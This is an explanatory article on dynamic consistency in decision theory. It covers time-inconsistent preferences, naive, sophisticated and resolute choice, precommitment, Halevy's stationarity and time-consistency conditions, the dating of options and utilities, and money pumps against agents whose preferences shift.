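# Dynamic consistency: preferences that shift over time and the dating of options and utilities

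## Plans, preferences and the dates they belong to

A person, firm or other agent is dynamically consistent when its preferences at different times rank the same options in the same way, so that the plan it preferred earlier is still the plan it prefers later. Someone who decides in January to start saving in March, but in March would rather start in May, is dynamically inconsistent. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with such an agent, and about what it should do when it discovers the inconsistency.

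The modern discussion grew out of a model that the economist Paul Samuelson built in 1937 to measure utility, the number that economists use to represent how much an agent values something. He proposed to infer utility from the way a person spreads spending over time, which required an assumption about how the person weighs later satisfactions against earlier ones. He assumed that the person adds up the utility of each moment's income after multiplying the utility at time t by e^(−πt), where π is a fixed rate of discount. Each further year of delay then reduces the weight of a satisfaction by the same proportion. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that discounted utility theory was a side product of this exercise, and quotes Samuelson calling the assumption "completely arbitrary". Samuelson also remarked, as a less important point, that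 the person would make the same spending decisions whether he discounted from the start of the period or afresh from each passing moment.

Robert Strotz took up that remark in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether a person who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today, and is free to reconsider it later, will follow it if everything turns out as he expected. Strotz answered that the person generally will not, except in a special case that includes Samuelson's discounting.

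### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem in which an agent may have to choose more than once. It branches from a single point. The branches at a choice point, usually drawn as a square, are the agent's options. The branches at a chance point, usually drawn as a circle, are possible events outside the agent's control. Every route through the tree ends in a final outcome, which describes what the agent ends up with in as much detail as matters to the agent.

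A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point in the tree that the agent could reach while following it. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that if the tree has no chance points, a plan picks out one path from the start to one final outcome. If the tree has chance points, the plan has to be conditional, such as "walk if it is dry and take the bus if it rains".

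Preferences rank options, and an agent holds them at a particular date. If we say only that someone prefers cake to fruit, we leave out two dates. The evaluation date is the day on which the person has this preference, and the delivery date is the day on which the cake or fruit would arrive. Much of the trouble in this subject comes from leaving one of them unstated.

### Two vouchers

An agent's choice between two vouchers illustrates the problem. Voucher S (the smaller, sooner one) pays 8 units on day 10, and voucher L (the larger, later one) pays 10 units on day 11. The agent counts a reward due today in full and multiplies any later reward by 0.7, however long the delay.

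| Evaluation date | Value of S | Value of L |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Day 10 | 8 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

From day 0 through day 9, both payments lie in the future, so the agent gives them the same weight and prefers the larger one, L. On day 10, S pays at once and counts for its full 8, while L is still a day away and counts for 7. The agent's preference has reversed, although the agent has learned nothing new. It knew on day 0 what each voucher would pay, and it could have worked out then what it would prefer on day 10.

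A single drop from full weight to 0.7 is a crude model of impatience, but the pattern is familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates it with two curves, one for a small early reward and one for a large late reward, each rising as its delivery date approaches. The preference reverses where the curves cross. The entry's example is a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers one more small indulgence first.

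Adding a free exchange turns the vouchers into a decision tree. On day 0 the agent takes S or L. On day 10, before S pays out, it may swap its voucher for the other one. The tree has one choice point on day 0 and two on day 10, one for each voucher the agent might be holding. Its four paths lead to only two distinct payments, 8 units on day 10 or 10 units on day 11.

An agent that takes L and later swaps it for S has departed from the plan it liked best on day 0. Its behaviour alone does not reveal this, because "take L, then swap" is also a plan, and the agent has carried it out. Lotito notes that, for this reason, every path through a tree counts as consistent on a looser notion of consistency that the economist Peter Hammond used in the early 1980s. To show that the agent is inconsistent, we also need to know what it preferred or intended on day 0. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality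 with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, accordingly takes dynamic consistency to be a match between intended and actual behaviour at later choice points. He adds that a theory based only on actual behaviour satisfies this condition by construction.

### Four ways of choosing

Agents can approach such a tree in at least four ways. The names for these are not quite settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, like many other works, uses "naive" and "myopic" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them.

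A myopic agent chooses whichever available option is better now, without considering the choices that follow. It takes L on day 0, because 7 is greater than 5.6, and swaps it for S on day 10, because 8 is greater than 7.

The naive agent looks further ahead than the myopic agent. It considers the whole tree and starts on the plan that now looks best, without asking whether it will carry the plan through. In the voucher case it starts on "take L and keep it" and gives that up on day 10, so it makes the same moves as the myopic agent. The two agents choose differently when a first step is worth nothing in itself. Suppose the choice on day 0 were between S and a blank ticket that the agent could exchange for L on day 10. The myopic agent would take S, but the naive agent would take the ticket because it could later exchange it for L.

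A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose at each later point, rules out every plan it would not complete, and chooses the best remaining plan. Here it foresees that it will finish day 10 with S whichever voucher it starts with, so it has no reason to prefer either voucher on day 0, and it collects 8 units.

Only the resolute agent gets the 10 units. It adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even where it would choose otherwise without the plan. It takes L, declines the swap on day 10 and waits a day. The philosopher Edward McClennen worked out this way of choosing in 1990, but whether it is rational, or even possible, has long been disputed.

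Sophisticated agents reason by backward induction, solving a tree from its last choices to its first. This takes three steps on the voucher tree.

1. Start with the choice points on day 10 and use the preferences of day 10. An agent holding L compares 7 for keeping it with 8 for swapping, and swaps. An agent holding S compares 8 with 7, and keeps it.
2. Replace each of those choice points by the outcome it leads to. Both become "8 units on day 10".
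3. Go back to day 0 and use the preferences of day 0. Taking S is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and so is taking L.

The procedure uses the agent's later preferences to predict later choices and its earlier preferences to evaluate plans. The first step removes the path worth 7 on day 0, so that path is not available at the third step. If an agent's preferences do not shift, the two sets of preferences agree, and working backwards is just a convenient way to find the best plan.

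Foresight doesn't help the agent here, but only because this tree offers no better option. Lotito retells an example from Hammond's 1976 work on changing tastes in which foresight helps a good deal. A person would most like to try a drug and stop before it does harm. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to carry on. The myopic chooser starts and becomes an addict, the outcome he originally ranked last. The sophisticated chooser foresees that he would not stop, so he never starts. The resolute chooser tries the drug and stops.

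### Ulysses and the mast

The voucher agent would also gain from foresight if the tree had one more branch. Suppose that on day 0 the issuer offers to stamp L as non-exchangeable. A stamped L is worth 7 on day 0 and everything else on offer is worth 5.6, so a sophisticated agent would accept the stamp and would give up as much as 1.4 units immediately to get it. Removing or penalising one's own later options in advance is called precommitment.

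The standard illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose singing makes sailors want to stay there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his problem as a tree with two choice points. At the first, he can have the crew tie him to the mast or sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches the second when he hears the song, and can then stay or sail on. Before he sets out, he would most like to hear the Sirens unrestrained and go home. His second preference is to get home after the humiliation of being tied up, and his last is to remain on the island for good. He also knows that the song will make him want to stay. A naive Ulysses treats all three plans as available, so he chooses the first, sails unrestrained and never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that he would not carry out that plan, so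 he asks to be tied to the mast.

Ulysses is hard to fault, given what he knows about himself. Some philosophers nevertheless hold, according to the encyclopedia entry, that he is not a model of rationality. His choice is good when he makes it, but he does worse over the whole voyage than he could have done, since a man able to keep to his course would have heard the song and come home without the ropes.

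Everyday precommitment is less drastic. Strotz's examples include savings plans that people join despite low returns, and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which cost him interest. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He reasoned that they cannot be sure what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also pay to keep options open. For example, a stamped voucher is a poor purchase if there might be an emergency on day 10.

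### Changed preferences, changed information, changed circumstances

That possibility shows why abandoning a plan is not in itself a sign of inconsistency. Suppose that on day 5 the agent reads that the issuer of L is near bankruptcy and now puts the chance of payment at one half. An agent that weighs payments by their probability values L at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, below the 5.6 of S. Its information has changed while its attitude to sooner and later payments has stayed the same. If the issuer instead cuts the payment on L from 10 units to 7, the circumstances have changed. L is now worth 4.9 and is not the same voucher that the agent ranked first on day 0.

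We can distinguish both cases from a change of preference by asking the agent on day 0 what it would want in each case. If asked about the issuer cutting L to 7 units, the agent would have answered S, as it later chooses, so a plan with a clause for that event would have survived. An agent whose preferences change gives different answers about what it wants if nothing unusual happens, L on day 0 and S on day 10, and no event in between explains the difference. Lotito's definition reflects this distinction by requiring an agent to carry out its plan only in the absence of new information or involuntary error.

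Hammond has read the story of the Sirens in two ways. In 1976 he treated it as a case of changing tastes, and fifty years later he treats it as a case of learning. The sailors who died on the island had pictured a decision tree with two routes, a short one past the island and a long one around it. They had left out the choice they would face on hearing the song, whether to sail on or to stay and die. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about that choice, then about stopping the crew's ears with wax, and finally about the mast. Hammond stresses that this is unlike ordinary statistical learning, in which evidence shifts the odds among possibilities already on the list, because Circe adds new possibilities to it. The learning reading fits the earlier sailors, who lacked information, while the changing-tastes reading fits Odysseus once Circe had warned him, because his remaining difficulty was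 a preference he knew he would acquire.

The voucher agent is in the same position, although it applies the same rule on day 10 as on day 0: full weight for today, 0.7 for anything later. Its tastes have in that sense stayed the same, but its ranking of the two payments has reversed. Strotz says of his consumer that the new discount function (the set of weights he gives to rewards according to when they arrive) is just the old one "shifted forward in time". His example is the champagne he might drink on 26 September. If he gives that pleasure extra weight because the day is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the date approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it will probably grow as September comes nearer, and he may not keep to a plan he made in the spring.

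## How options and utilities must be dated

Suppose that on Monday a woman prefers salad to pizza, and on Tuesday she prefers pizza to salad. This description gives two evaluation dates but no delivery dates, so it is consistent with at least three different sets of preferences.

She may like salad on Mondays and pizza on Tuesdays. If so, she would give the same answers about both dinners on either day, and none of her preferences has shifted. She may instead have changed her mind about a single meal, Friday's dinner. Or she may have one preference that never changes, for pizza tonight and salad on any later night. On Monday she would then prefer salad for Tuesday's dinner, but on Tuesday she would prefer pizza, because that dinner is now tonight's.

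If a person always wants pizza tonight and salad on later nights, whether her preferences have changed depends on how we describe the options. A relative description, such as "pizza tonight", names a delay from the present, so it refers to a different dinner each day. A dated description, such as "pizza on 6 May", always refers to the same dinner. She answers questions in relative terms the same way every day, but her answer about 6 May changes from salad to pizza when that day arrives.

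Strotz's example of the birthday champagne relies on the same distinction. Starting from a passage of his about it, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) studied whether people treat a wait differently when an experimenter gives them a date instead of a number of days, in *The Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*.

Preferences can be compared across time only if their objects are described with dates. A participant in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, explains why with the sentence "It's Friday". A history is a complete course of events, past and future. Whether someone receives 100 dollars on 5 May is a fact about a history. Whether it is Friday is not, because every history longer than a week contains both Fridays and other days. Similarly, "100 dollars tomorrow" can be true on 4 May and false on 5 May of the same history. Another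 participant objects that someone who has lost track of the days can learn something from "It's Friday". That is true, but such a person learns where he is in the history. He and his later self can affect only the history they share, so to find out whether they disagree, we have to compare how each wants that history to go.

### Green at weekends, red on weekdays

Leaving out delivery dates can make a sensible customer look exploited. The same discussion describes a person who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays a dollar to trade shirts every Saturday and another every Monday. An observer who records only the colours sees her pay to exchange red for green and then green for red, ending up with her original shirt and two dollars poorer. This looks like a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for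 free.

Once the options are dated, she is buying green for Saturday and Sunday and red for Monday. On Saturday she already wants red for Monday, and on Monday she is still glad she wore green at the weekend. She could have saved two dollars by keeping the red shirt on throughout, but at every evaluation date she prefers the week she paid for, so nobody is exploiting her.

However, dating the options does not justify every pattern of trade. In a variation on the example, the trader holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He exchanges the red ticket for a yellow one, exchanges that for a green one, and then pays a dollar to exchange the green ticket for his original red one. All three tickets are for the same day, so he cannot explain the trades by saying that he wanted different shirts on different days. If he cares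 only about money and what he wears on which day, he has ended up with something he thinks is worse than not trading at all.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The economist Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three conditions on preferences over dated payments. Write (x, d) for a payment of x on date d, and ∼ₜ for indifference at evaluation date t. Let s be any other evaluation date, and let a and b be two delays. All three conditions begin with the same judgement, made at date t, that x after a delay of a is exactly as good as y after a delay of b:

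(x, t+a) ∼ₜ (y, t+b)

Each condition then requires this judgement to hold if and only if a certain other judgement holds.

| Condition | The other judgement | What moves from t to s |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | (x, s+a) ∼ₜ (y, s+b) | The delivery dates only |
| Time invariance | (x, s+a) ∼ₛ (y, s+b) | The delivery dates and the evaluation date |
| Time consistency | (x, t+a) ∼ₛ (y, t+b) | The evaluation date only |

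Stationarity concerns preferences at a single evaluation date. If an agent is indifferent today between two payments, it must also be indifferent today between the same two payments when both arrive a month later. Time invariance compares preferences at two evaluation dates, with each payment described by its delay from the evaluation date. If an agent is indifferent today between 100 dollars now and 105 in a week, it must be indifferent next month between 100 dollars then and 105 a week after that. Time consistency also compares preferences at two evaluation dates, but the payments keep their calendar dates, and the agent must rank them the same way as they come nearer.

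Halevy proves that any two of these conditions imply the third. The proof takes two steps in each case, and every step can be reversed.

1. Assume time invariance and time consistency. From (x, t+a) ∼ₜ (y, t+b), time invariance gives (x, s+a) ∼ₛ (y, s+b). Those are now dated payments that the agent ranks equally at s, so by time consistency it ranks them equally at t as well: (x, s+a) ∼ₜ (y, s+b). This is stationarity.
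2. Assume time invariance and stationarity. Time invariance again gives (x, s+a) ∼ₛ (y, s+b). Stationarity at date s allows both payments to move back to their original dates, which gives (x, t+a) ∼ₛ (y, t+b). This is time consistency.
3. Assume time consistency and stationarity. Time consistency gives (x, t+a) ∼ₛ (y, t+b), and stationarity at date s moves both payments to give (x, s+a) ∼ₛ (y, s+b). This is time invariance.

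The conditions work the same way with preference in place of indifference, so they can be applied to the two vouchers, S for 8 units on day 10 and L for 10 units on day 11. The agent that gives full weight to today and 0.7 to any later day satisfies time invariance, because it applies the same rule every day. Its preferences on day 0 already violate stationarity. It prefers 8 units immediately to 10 on day 1, because it values them at 8 and 7, but if both payments move ten days later, the values become 5.6 and 7 and the ranking reverses. By the proposition, an agent that satisfies time invariance and violates stationarity must also violate time consistency. This agent does so on day 10, when it swaps L for S.

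A different agent could make the same swap because it becomes more impatient. Suppose that when it evaluates payments on any day through day 9, it multiplies them by 0.9 for each day of delay, and that from day 10 on it uses 0.7 instead. On day 0 it values S at 8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.79, and L at 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.14. On day 10 it values them at 8 and 7. Its preferences are stationary at each evaluation date, because the ranking of two payments depends only on their sizes and the gap between them. Questioning it only on day 0 would therefore not reveal that its preferences will change.

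Suppose an agent's birthday is on day 10, and at every evaluation date it counts payments received on its birthday double and all other payments at face value. It always values S at 16 and L at 10, so it never wants to swap. But its preferences are not stationary, because if both payments arrived a day later, it would value S at 8 and L at 10 and choose L.

| Agent | Stationarity | Time invariance | Time consistency |
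|---|---|---|---|
| Gives today full weight and later days 0.7 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Becomes more impatient on day 10 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Counts its birthday double | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Always multiplies by 0.9 per day of delay | Holds | Holds | Holds |

No agent can satisfy exactly two of the conditions, so stationarity and time consistency are equivalent once time invariance is assumed. This is why so many discussions treat them as the same thing. *a new argument for edu* (the initials stand for exponential discounted utility) reports the common view, based on Strotz's result, that violating stationarity leads to preference reversal. The inference is sound for Strotz's consumer, whose discounting depends on distance from the present, but it fails for the agent with the birthday. Halevy describes time invariance as an implicit assumption in most of the literature, and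 many students in his experiment violated it.

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes a model in which a group's preferences violate stationarity and time invariance but are time consistent. Suppose, for example, that a group has two members, one who multiplies the value of a unit by 0.9 for each day of delay and one who multiplies it by 0.5. On day 0, the group gives each calendar day the average of their two weights. Day 0 then has a weight of 1 and day 1 a weight of 0.7, so the group prefers 8 units on day 0 to 10 on day 1. The impatient member's weights for days 10 and 11 are close to zero, so the group's weight for day 11 is about 0.9 times its weight for day 10. On day 0 the group therefore prefers L (10 units on day 11) to S (8 units on day 10). If it keeps the weights it fixed on day 0, it will still prefer L on day 10. If it instead averages its members'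 weights afresh on day 10, as time invariance would require, day 10 will get a weight of 1 and day 11 a weight of 0.7, and the group will switch from L to S.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, extend the argument to payments that arrive at an uncertain time, such as the return on a project that may finish late. They suppose that both payments are postponed by the same random delay, which is unrelated to the original uncertainty about timing. If the agent knew the length of the delay, time invariance and time consistency would together leave its ranking of the payments unchanged. Because this holds for every possible length, they conclude that the agent should make the same choice before learning the length. This last step relies on a further kind of consistency, between preferences before and after receiving information.

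The terms in this literature are easy to misread. Halevy's condition of time invariance concerns options described by their delay from the evaluation date, not phrases such as "100 dollars on 5 May", whose meaning does not vary with time. He likens it to measuring time with a stopwatch, which the agent in effect restarts at each evaluation date. An agent can satisfy the condition and, for that reason, change its mind about 5 May. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) applies the word "stationary" to preferences in which the weight of a delivery date depends only on its distance from the evaluation date. In Halevy's vocabulary those preferences are time invariant, and they are not stationary unless the discounting takes a special form.

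### Wine today and wine in ten days

Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity*, a post on his philosophy blog, that time invariance does not precisely capture the idea that an agent's tastes have not changed. Suppose you enjoy an occasional glass of wine but don't want to drink every day. You had no wine yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and know that you will have some in nine days. You may reasonably prefer wine today to no wine today, but no wine in ten days to wine in ten days.

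These preferences are not stationary, because moving the choice ten days later reverses them. Yet they do not conflict between dates. You think now that you should skip the wine on day 10, and you will still think so on day 10, after a glass the evening before. By Halevy's proposition, you must therefore violate time invariance, and you do, since you prefer "wine today" to "no wine today" on day 0 but not on day 10, when you prefer "no wine today". But nobody would call this a change in your tastes, because on both days you like wine after a day without it and dislike it after a day with it.

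The example doesn't refute the proposition, which applies only to agents who satisfy two of the conditions, because you satisfy only time consistency. Schwarz objects to how the conditions describe options. They treat "wine on day 10" as an option an agent can rank regardless of what it drinks on day 9. In his view, this tacitly assumes that the agent values each date independently of the others, and most people do not. Halevy denies in a footnote that he imposes this restriction, and Schwarz replies that the denial is false if his own diagnosis is correct.

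The conditions can be stated without assuming independence if "x on date d" stands for a whole history in which the agent receives x on that date and nothing else ever happens. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein mentioned this reading in their 1982 paper, the source of the usual definition of stationarity. But Schwarz observes that almost no realistic choice has this form. A student who is offered 100 dollars in four weeks would receive it on top of whatever else they have by then. Halevy himself suggests that shortage of cash explains some of the apparent changes in his students' preferences, and being short of cash in week 4 has much the same effect as a glass of wine on day 9. In practice, then, anyone who applies the conditions must either assume independence or describe the circumstances of each payment.

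An obvious remedy, which Tjalling Koopmans adopted in 1960, is to let agents rank whole streams of consumption instead of single payments. In his version of stationarity, an agent that prefers one stream to another must still prefer it when both are delayed by one period and the same item is added at the start of each. The wine drinker violates this version too. She prefers a stream with wine today and none afterwards to one with no wine. But if a glass of wine is added at the start of both streams, she prefers the one with no wine after that glass.

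Koopmans's streams run only from the present into the future, and Schwarz argues that this is not enough. On day 0 the drinker chooses between a future that starts with wine and one that does not. On day 10 she faces the same two futures and makes the opposite choice. The streams leave out what explains the change, which is the glass of wine she drank the day before. If the streams also include the past, the options on day 10 differ from those on day 0, because both now contain wine on the previous day.

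Time invariance can then become a condition on whole histories. If the agent's entire past and future move ten days later, and the evaluation date moves with them, the agent's ranking must stay the same. The wine drinker satisfies this condition. Together with time consistency, the condition implies only that her ranking would stay the same if both histories, including their pasts, moved along the calendar. It does not imply the original form of stationarity, in which the wine moves but the previous evening does not.

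Someone who accepts this still has to decide how much of the past to include. An earlier glass of wine is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether an abandoned plan, or a chance the agent took and lost, should count as part of an outcome.

### Putting dates on utilities

Utility functions need the same two dates. The function Uₜ(h) gives the utility that an agent assigns at evaluation date t to a history h, which specifies the delivery date of each payment. If the agent ranks L above S on day 0 and below it on day 10, the utility function has changed from U₀ to U₁₀, but L and S have not changed.

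An agent's utilities can change from one date to another without its preferences changing. The agent that multiplies by 0.9 for every day of delay gives S and L utilities of 2.79 and 3.14 on day 0, and 8 and 9 on day 10. Both rise by a factor of 1/0.9¹⁰, about 2.87, so their ranking stays the same. For the agent that gives later days a flat 0.7, S rises from 5.6 to 8 while L stays at 7. This reverses the ranking, so no positive factor, with or without an added constant, turns the earlier pair into the later one.

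The general rule covers prospects that involve chance. Suppose that at each date the agent ranks prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Two evaluation dates t and s then agree about every prospect exactly when

Uₛ(h) = k × Uₜ(h) + c

for every history h, where k is a positive number and c is any constant. If the equation holds, the expected utility of every prospect at s is k times its expected utility at t, plus c, so the order of the prospects cannot change.

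Conversely, suppose the agent's preferences are the same at dates s and t. Choose two histories, G and B, such that the agent prefers G to B. For any history h ranked between them, there is some probability p at which the agent, at date t, is indifferent between h and a gamble that yields G with probability p and B otherwise. So Uₜ(h) = p × Uₜ(G) + (1 − p) × Uₜ(B). Because the agent's preferences are the same at s, the agent is indifferent there for the same p, and the same equation holds with Uₛ in place of Uₜ. Both utilities are therefore increasing linear functions of p, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A similar argument covers histories better than G or worse than B.

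An agent that ranks histories in the same order on two dates may still have different preferences over gambles on those dates, so the same ordering doesn't guarantee consistency. For example, an agent might assign three histories utilities of 0, 4 and 10 on Monday and 0, 9 and 10 on Tuesday. An even chance of the best or the worst history has an expected utility of 5 on both days, so the agent prefers this gamble to the middle history on Monday but prefers the middle history on Tuesday.

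The rule also explains why Samuelson's consumer could restart his discounting at each moment without changing his decisions. Restarting at time t multiplies the weight of every later moment by the positive factor e^(πt). It also drops the satisfactions he has already had. These are the same in every plan still open to him, so dropping them only subtracts a constant.

### Whole histories and sums of moments

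Samuelson built the utility of a life from the utilities of its moments, and many models still use this method. *Aggregating utility across time*, another philosophical blog post, contrasts this method, which is popular in artificial intelligence, with assigning a utility directly to the whole sequence of moments.

Adding up momentary utilities runs into trouble when a choice affects how many moments there will be. The post compares a long, barely tolerable life of eleven stages, each with utility 1, with a short, happy life of one stage with utility 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every stage changes the totals to −11 for the long life and 8 for the short one. Decision theorists normally regard such a subtraction as a harmless change of scale, like moving the zero on a thermometer. Here it reverses the ranking, because it takes away 22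 units from the long life and only 2 from the short one. Anyone who adds up momentary utilities therefore needs a meaningful zero, a point at which a moment is neither worth having nor worth avoiding.

Averaging removes the dependence on where the zero is set, but it has other odd results. A long life with −10 at every stage has a better average than a short one with −11. A life with six happy stages at 10 has a higher average if it ends with one miserable stage at −5 (about 7.9) than if it ends with three acceptable stages at 3 (about 7.7). Someone might have such preferences, but it would be strange to require everyone to have them.

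The wine drinker example shows that addition can fail even when the number of moments is fixed. Suppose she has just had a day without wine and is choosing for the next two days. She wants wine on the second day if she has none on the first, but not if she has wine on the first. In a sum, the first day contributes the same amount to both sides of each comparison and cancels out. Wine on the second day would then need a higher utility than no wine to fit her preference after a dry day, and a lower one to fit her preference after a day with wine. No assignment of numbers to the separate days can do both, even if the numbers differ from day to day. A model-builder could treat "wine after a dry day" and "wine after a wine day" as two different goods, but then the utility of a day's wine would still depend on what she drank the day before.

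Assigning utility to the whole sequence avoids these problems. The utility represents how the agent ranks that sequence against others at a particular evaluation date, and it need not measure how much the agent likes each stage when it arrives. For a choice on day 0, *Aggregating utility across time* treats the agent's preferences on day 0 as the relevant ones, even if the agent expects to have others later.

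Whole histories are unwieldy. One participant in *a confusion about preference orderings* objected that nobody ever chooses between complete descriptions of the rest of their life, and that a theory about such choices is compatible with almost any behaviour. The reply to the first objection was that an agent can treat histories as a single outcome whenever it is indifferent between them, so a description can leave out anything the agent does not care about. Someone buying a shirt, for example, does not need to specify where each particle was in 10,000 BC.

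### The least a description can contain

A calendar date still may not be enough. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, imagine people choosing a week ahead between a healthy snack and an unhealthy one. On the day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of having eaten too much and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise they prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 units (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1), so they choose it. Given the chance to revise on the day, four out of five switch. The snack's delivery date is fixed, and they switch only because they have learned how full they are, much as the voucher agent learned about the issuer's finances.

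An option's description must therefore state what the agent receives, on which calendar date, and under what conditions, along with any earlier or later events that affect how much the agent wants it. The preference must also be dated. For example, on Monday the woman who always wants pizza tonight might prefer salad to pizza for dinner on Tuesday 6 May, given an ordinary appetite and no pizza the night before. On Tuesday, under the same conditions, she might prefer pizza to salad for that dinner.

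## How shifting preferences can be exploited

A seller can profit from the voucher agent by trading with it twice, once before its preference reverses and once after. The agent starts with S, which pays 8 units on day 10. On day 0 the seller offers to replace it with L, which pays 10 units on day 11, for a fee of 0.5. The agent pays the fee at once, so the fee counts in full. It compares 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 for L with 5.6 for S, and accepts. On day 10 the seller offers to swap the vouchers back for another 0.5. The agent now compares 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 with 7, and accepts again. It has the voucher it started with and is 1 unit poorer. (The prices in this example and the next are illustrative and come from no published source.)

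A naive agent makes both trades even though it looks at the whole tree. On day 0 it sees three plans: keep S (valued at 5.6), buy L and keep it (6.5), or buy L and swap back (0.7 × 7.5 − 0.5 = 4.75). It starts on the second plan but carries out the third, which it ranked last.

A sophisticated agent refuses the first trade. It knows that if it held L on day 10, it would pay to swap back to S, so it can only choose between keeping S, which is worth 5.6, and trading for L and then swapping back, which is worth 4.75. On day 10 it still wants S, so the seller has no trade it would accept.

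### Paying to remove an offer

The seller can still make money from the sophisticated agent by charging to withdraw a future offer. This time the agent starts with L. It knows that on day 10 the seller will offer it S in exchange for L and a fee of 0.5, and that it will accept. On day 0 the seller proposes to withdraw the day-10 offer for a fee of 0.4.

| Choice on day 0 | What the agent ends up with | Value on day 0 |
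|---|---|---|
| Pay 0.4 | L | 7 − 0.4 = 6.6 |
| Do not pay | S, less a fee of 0.5 on day 10 | 0.7 × (8 − 0.5) = 5.25 |

The agent pays 0.4 for a voucher it already had. Refusing both offers would have let it keep L for nothing, an outcome worth 7 on day 0, but it cannot rely on itself to refuse the second. It pays because it foresees this problem. A naive agent would expect to turn down the swap on day 10 and would see no reason to spend anything on day 0.

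This is the same kind of purchase as the non-exchangeable stamp or the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, except that here the seller creates the temptation and then charges to remove it. The threat is believable because a patient seller would gladly give up 8 units on day 10 for a fee plus 10 units on day 11.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes two trades that leave an agent worse off whether or not she has foresight. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. On Monday she trades 20 Wednesday units for 30 Thursday units, leaving her with 40 and 90. On Tuesday she trades 40 Thursday units for 10 Wednesday units, leaving her with 50 and 50. She has lost 10 units on each of the two days and gained nothing on any other day.

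Alice could foresee all this and still make both trades, because the second offer will come whether or not she takes the first, and she will accept it either way. If she refuses on Monday, she will end up with 70 and 20, which by Monday's standards is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86 Wednesday units. Making both trades is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90, so she accepts the first trade to reduce the loss she expects to cause on Tuesday. Refusing both would be worth 108, but on Monday she cannot ensure that she will refuse on Tuesday.

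### Cycles and dates

The best-known money pump exploits cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The trader with tickets for Monday's shirt had such preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500, and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. When two salaries are close, the academic goes by prestige, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays so much more than A that he prefers C to A.

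He starts with contract A. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, taking a 20-dollar bribe each time. He is back to contract A and 60 dollars poorer, and the dean offers him C again.

He could avoid this by never paying to get what he prefers. Gustafsson rules that out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the preferred option.

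The dean can start again because the academic's preferences stay the same throughout, and whichever contract the academic holds, there is another he would pay to have. The voucher agent's preference changes only once, so after swapping back to S it will not pay for L again. The seller needs a new pair of dated rewards to make a second profit.

The seller can also take only a limited amount from each pair. On day 0 the agent will pay anything less than 1.4 units to replace S with L, and on day 10 anything less than 1 unit to change back, so a naive agent loses less than 2.4. A sophisticated agent that starts with L loses less than 2.1. If the seller raises the day 10 fee to just under 1 unit, the agent will still accept the swap, and on day 0 that outcome is worth just over 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Keeping L is worth 7, so the agent will pay up to the difference to have the offer withdrawn. These sums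 are small, but a seller who could issue a new pair of vouchers every day could collect them every day.

### What a fair pump requires

Anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, even an agent with time-consistent preferences, such as the one that multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay. On day 0 this agent values L at about 0.35 more than S, so it will pay 0.2 to exchange S for L. If it then learns on day 5 that L has only an even chance of paying, it will value L at about 2.7 and S at about 4.7, and will pay another 0.2 to change back. A seller who knew about the issuer's troubles on day 0 would make 0.4 from these trades, and the agent would lose that money only because it didn't have the same information.

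For this reason Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, and that the exploiter use no knowledge of what will happen that is unavailable to the agent. The second voucher pump meets both requirements. The agent knows about the day 10 offer, knows its own discount function, and can work out everything the seller can.

If the seller hid the day 10 offer, even a sophisticated agent would lose in the first voucher pump. It would buy L on day 0, believing that no later swap would be available, and then pay for the swap when it was offered on day 10. It would lose 1 unit, the same as the naive agent, but because of the concealment.

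The naive agent is a harder case, because the seller predicts the reversal and the agent doesn't. The pump is probably still fair by Gustafsson's condition, since the agent knew its own discount function and could have worked out the reversal from it. But a person who has no idea that his preferences are about to change lacks knowledge about himself that the seller has, and the fault may lie in his self-knowledge. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has suggested testing instead whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, and a hidden offer fails both tests.

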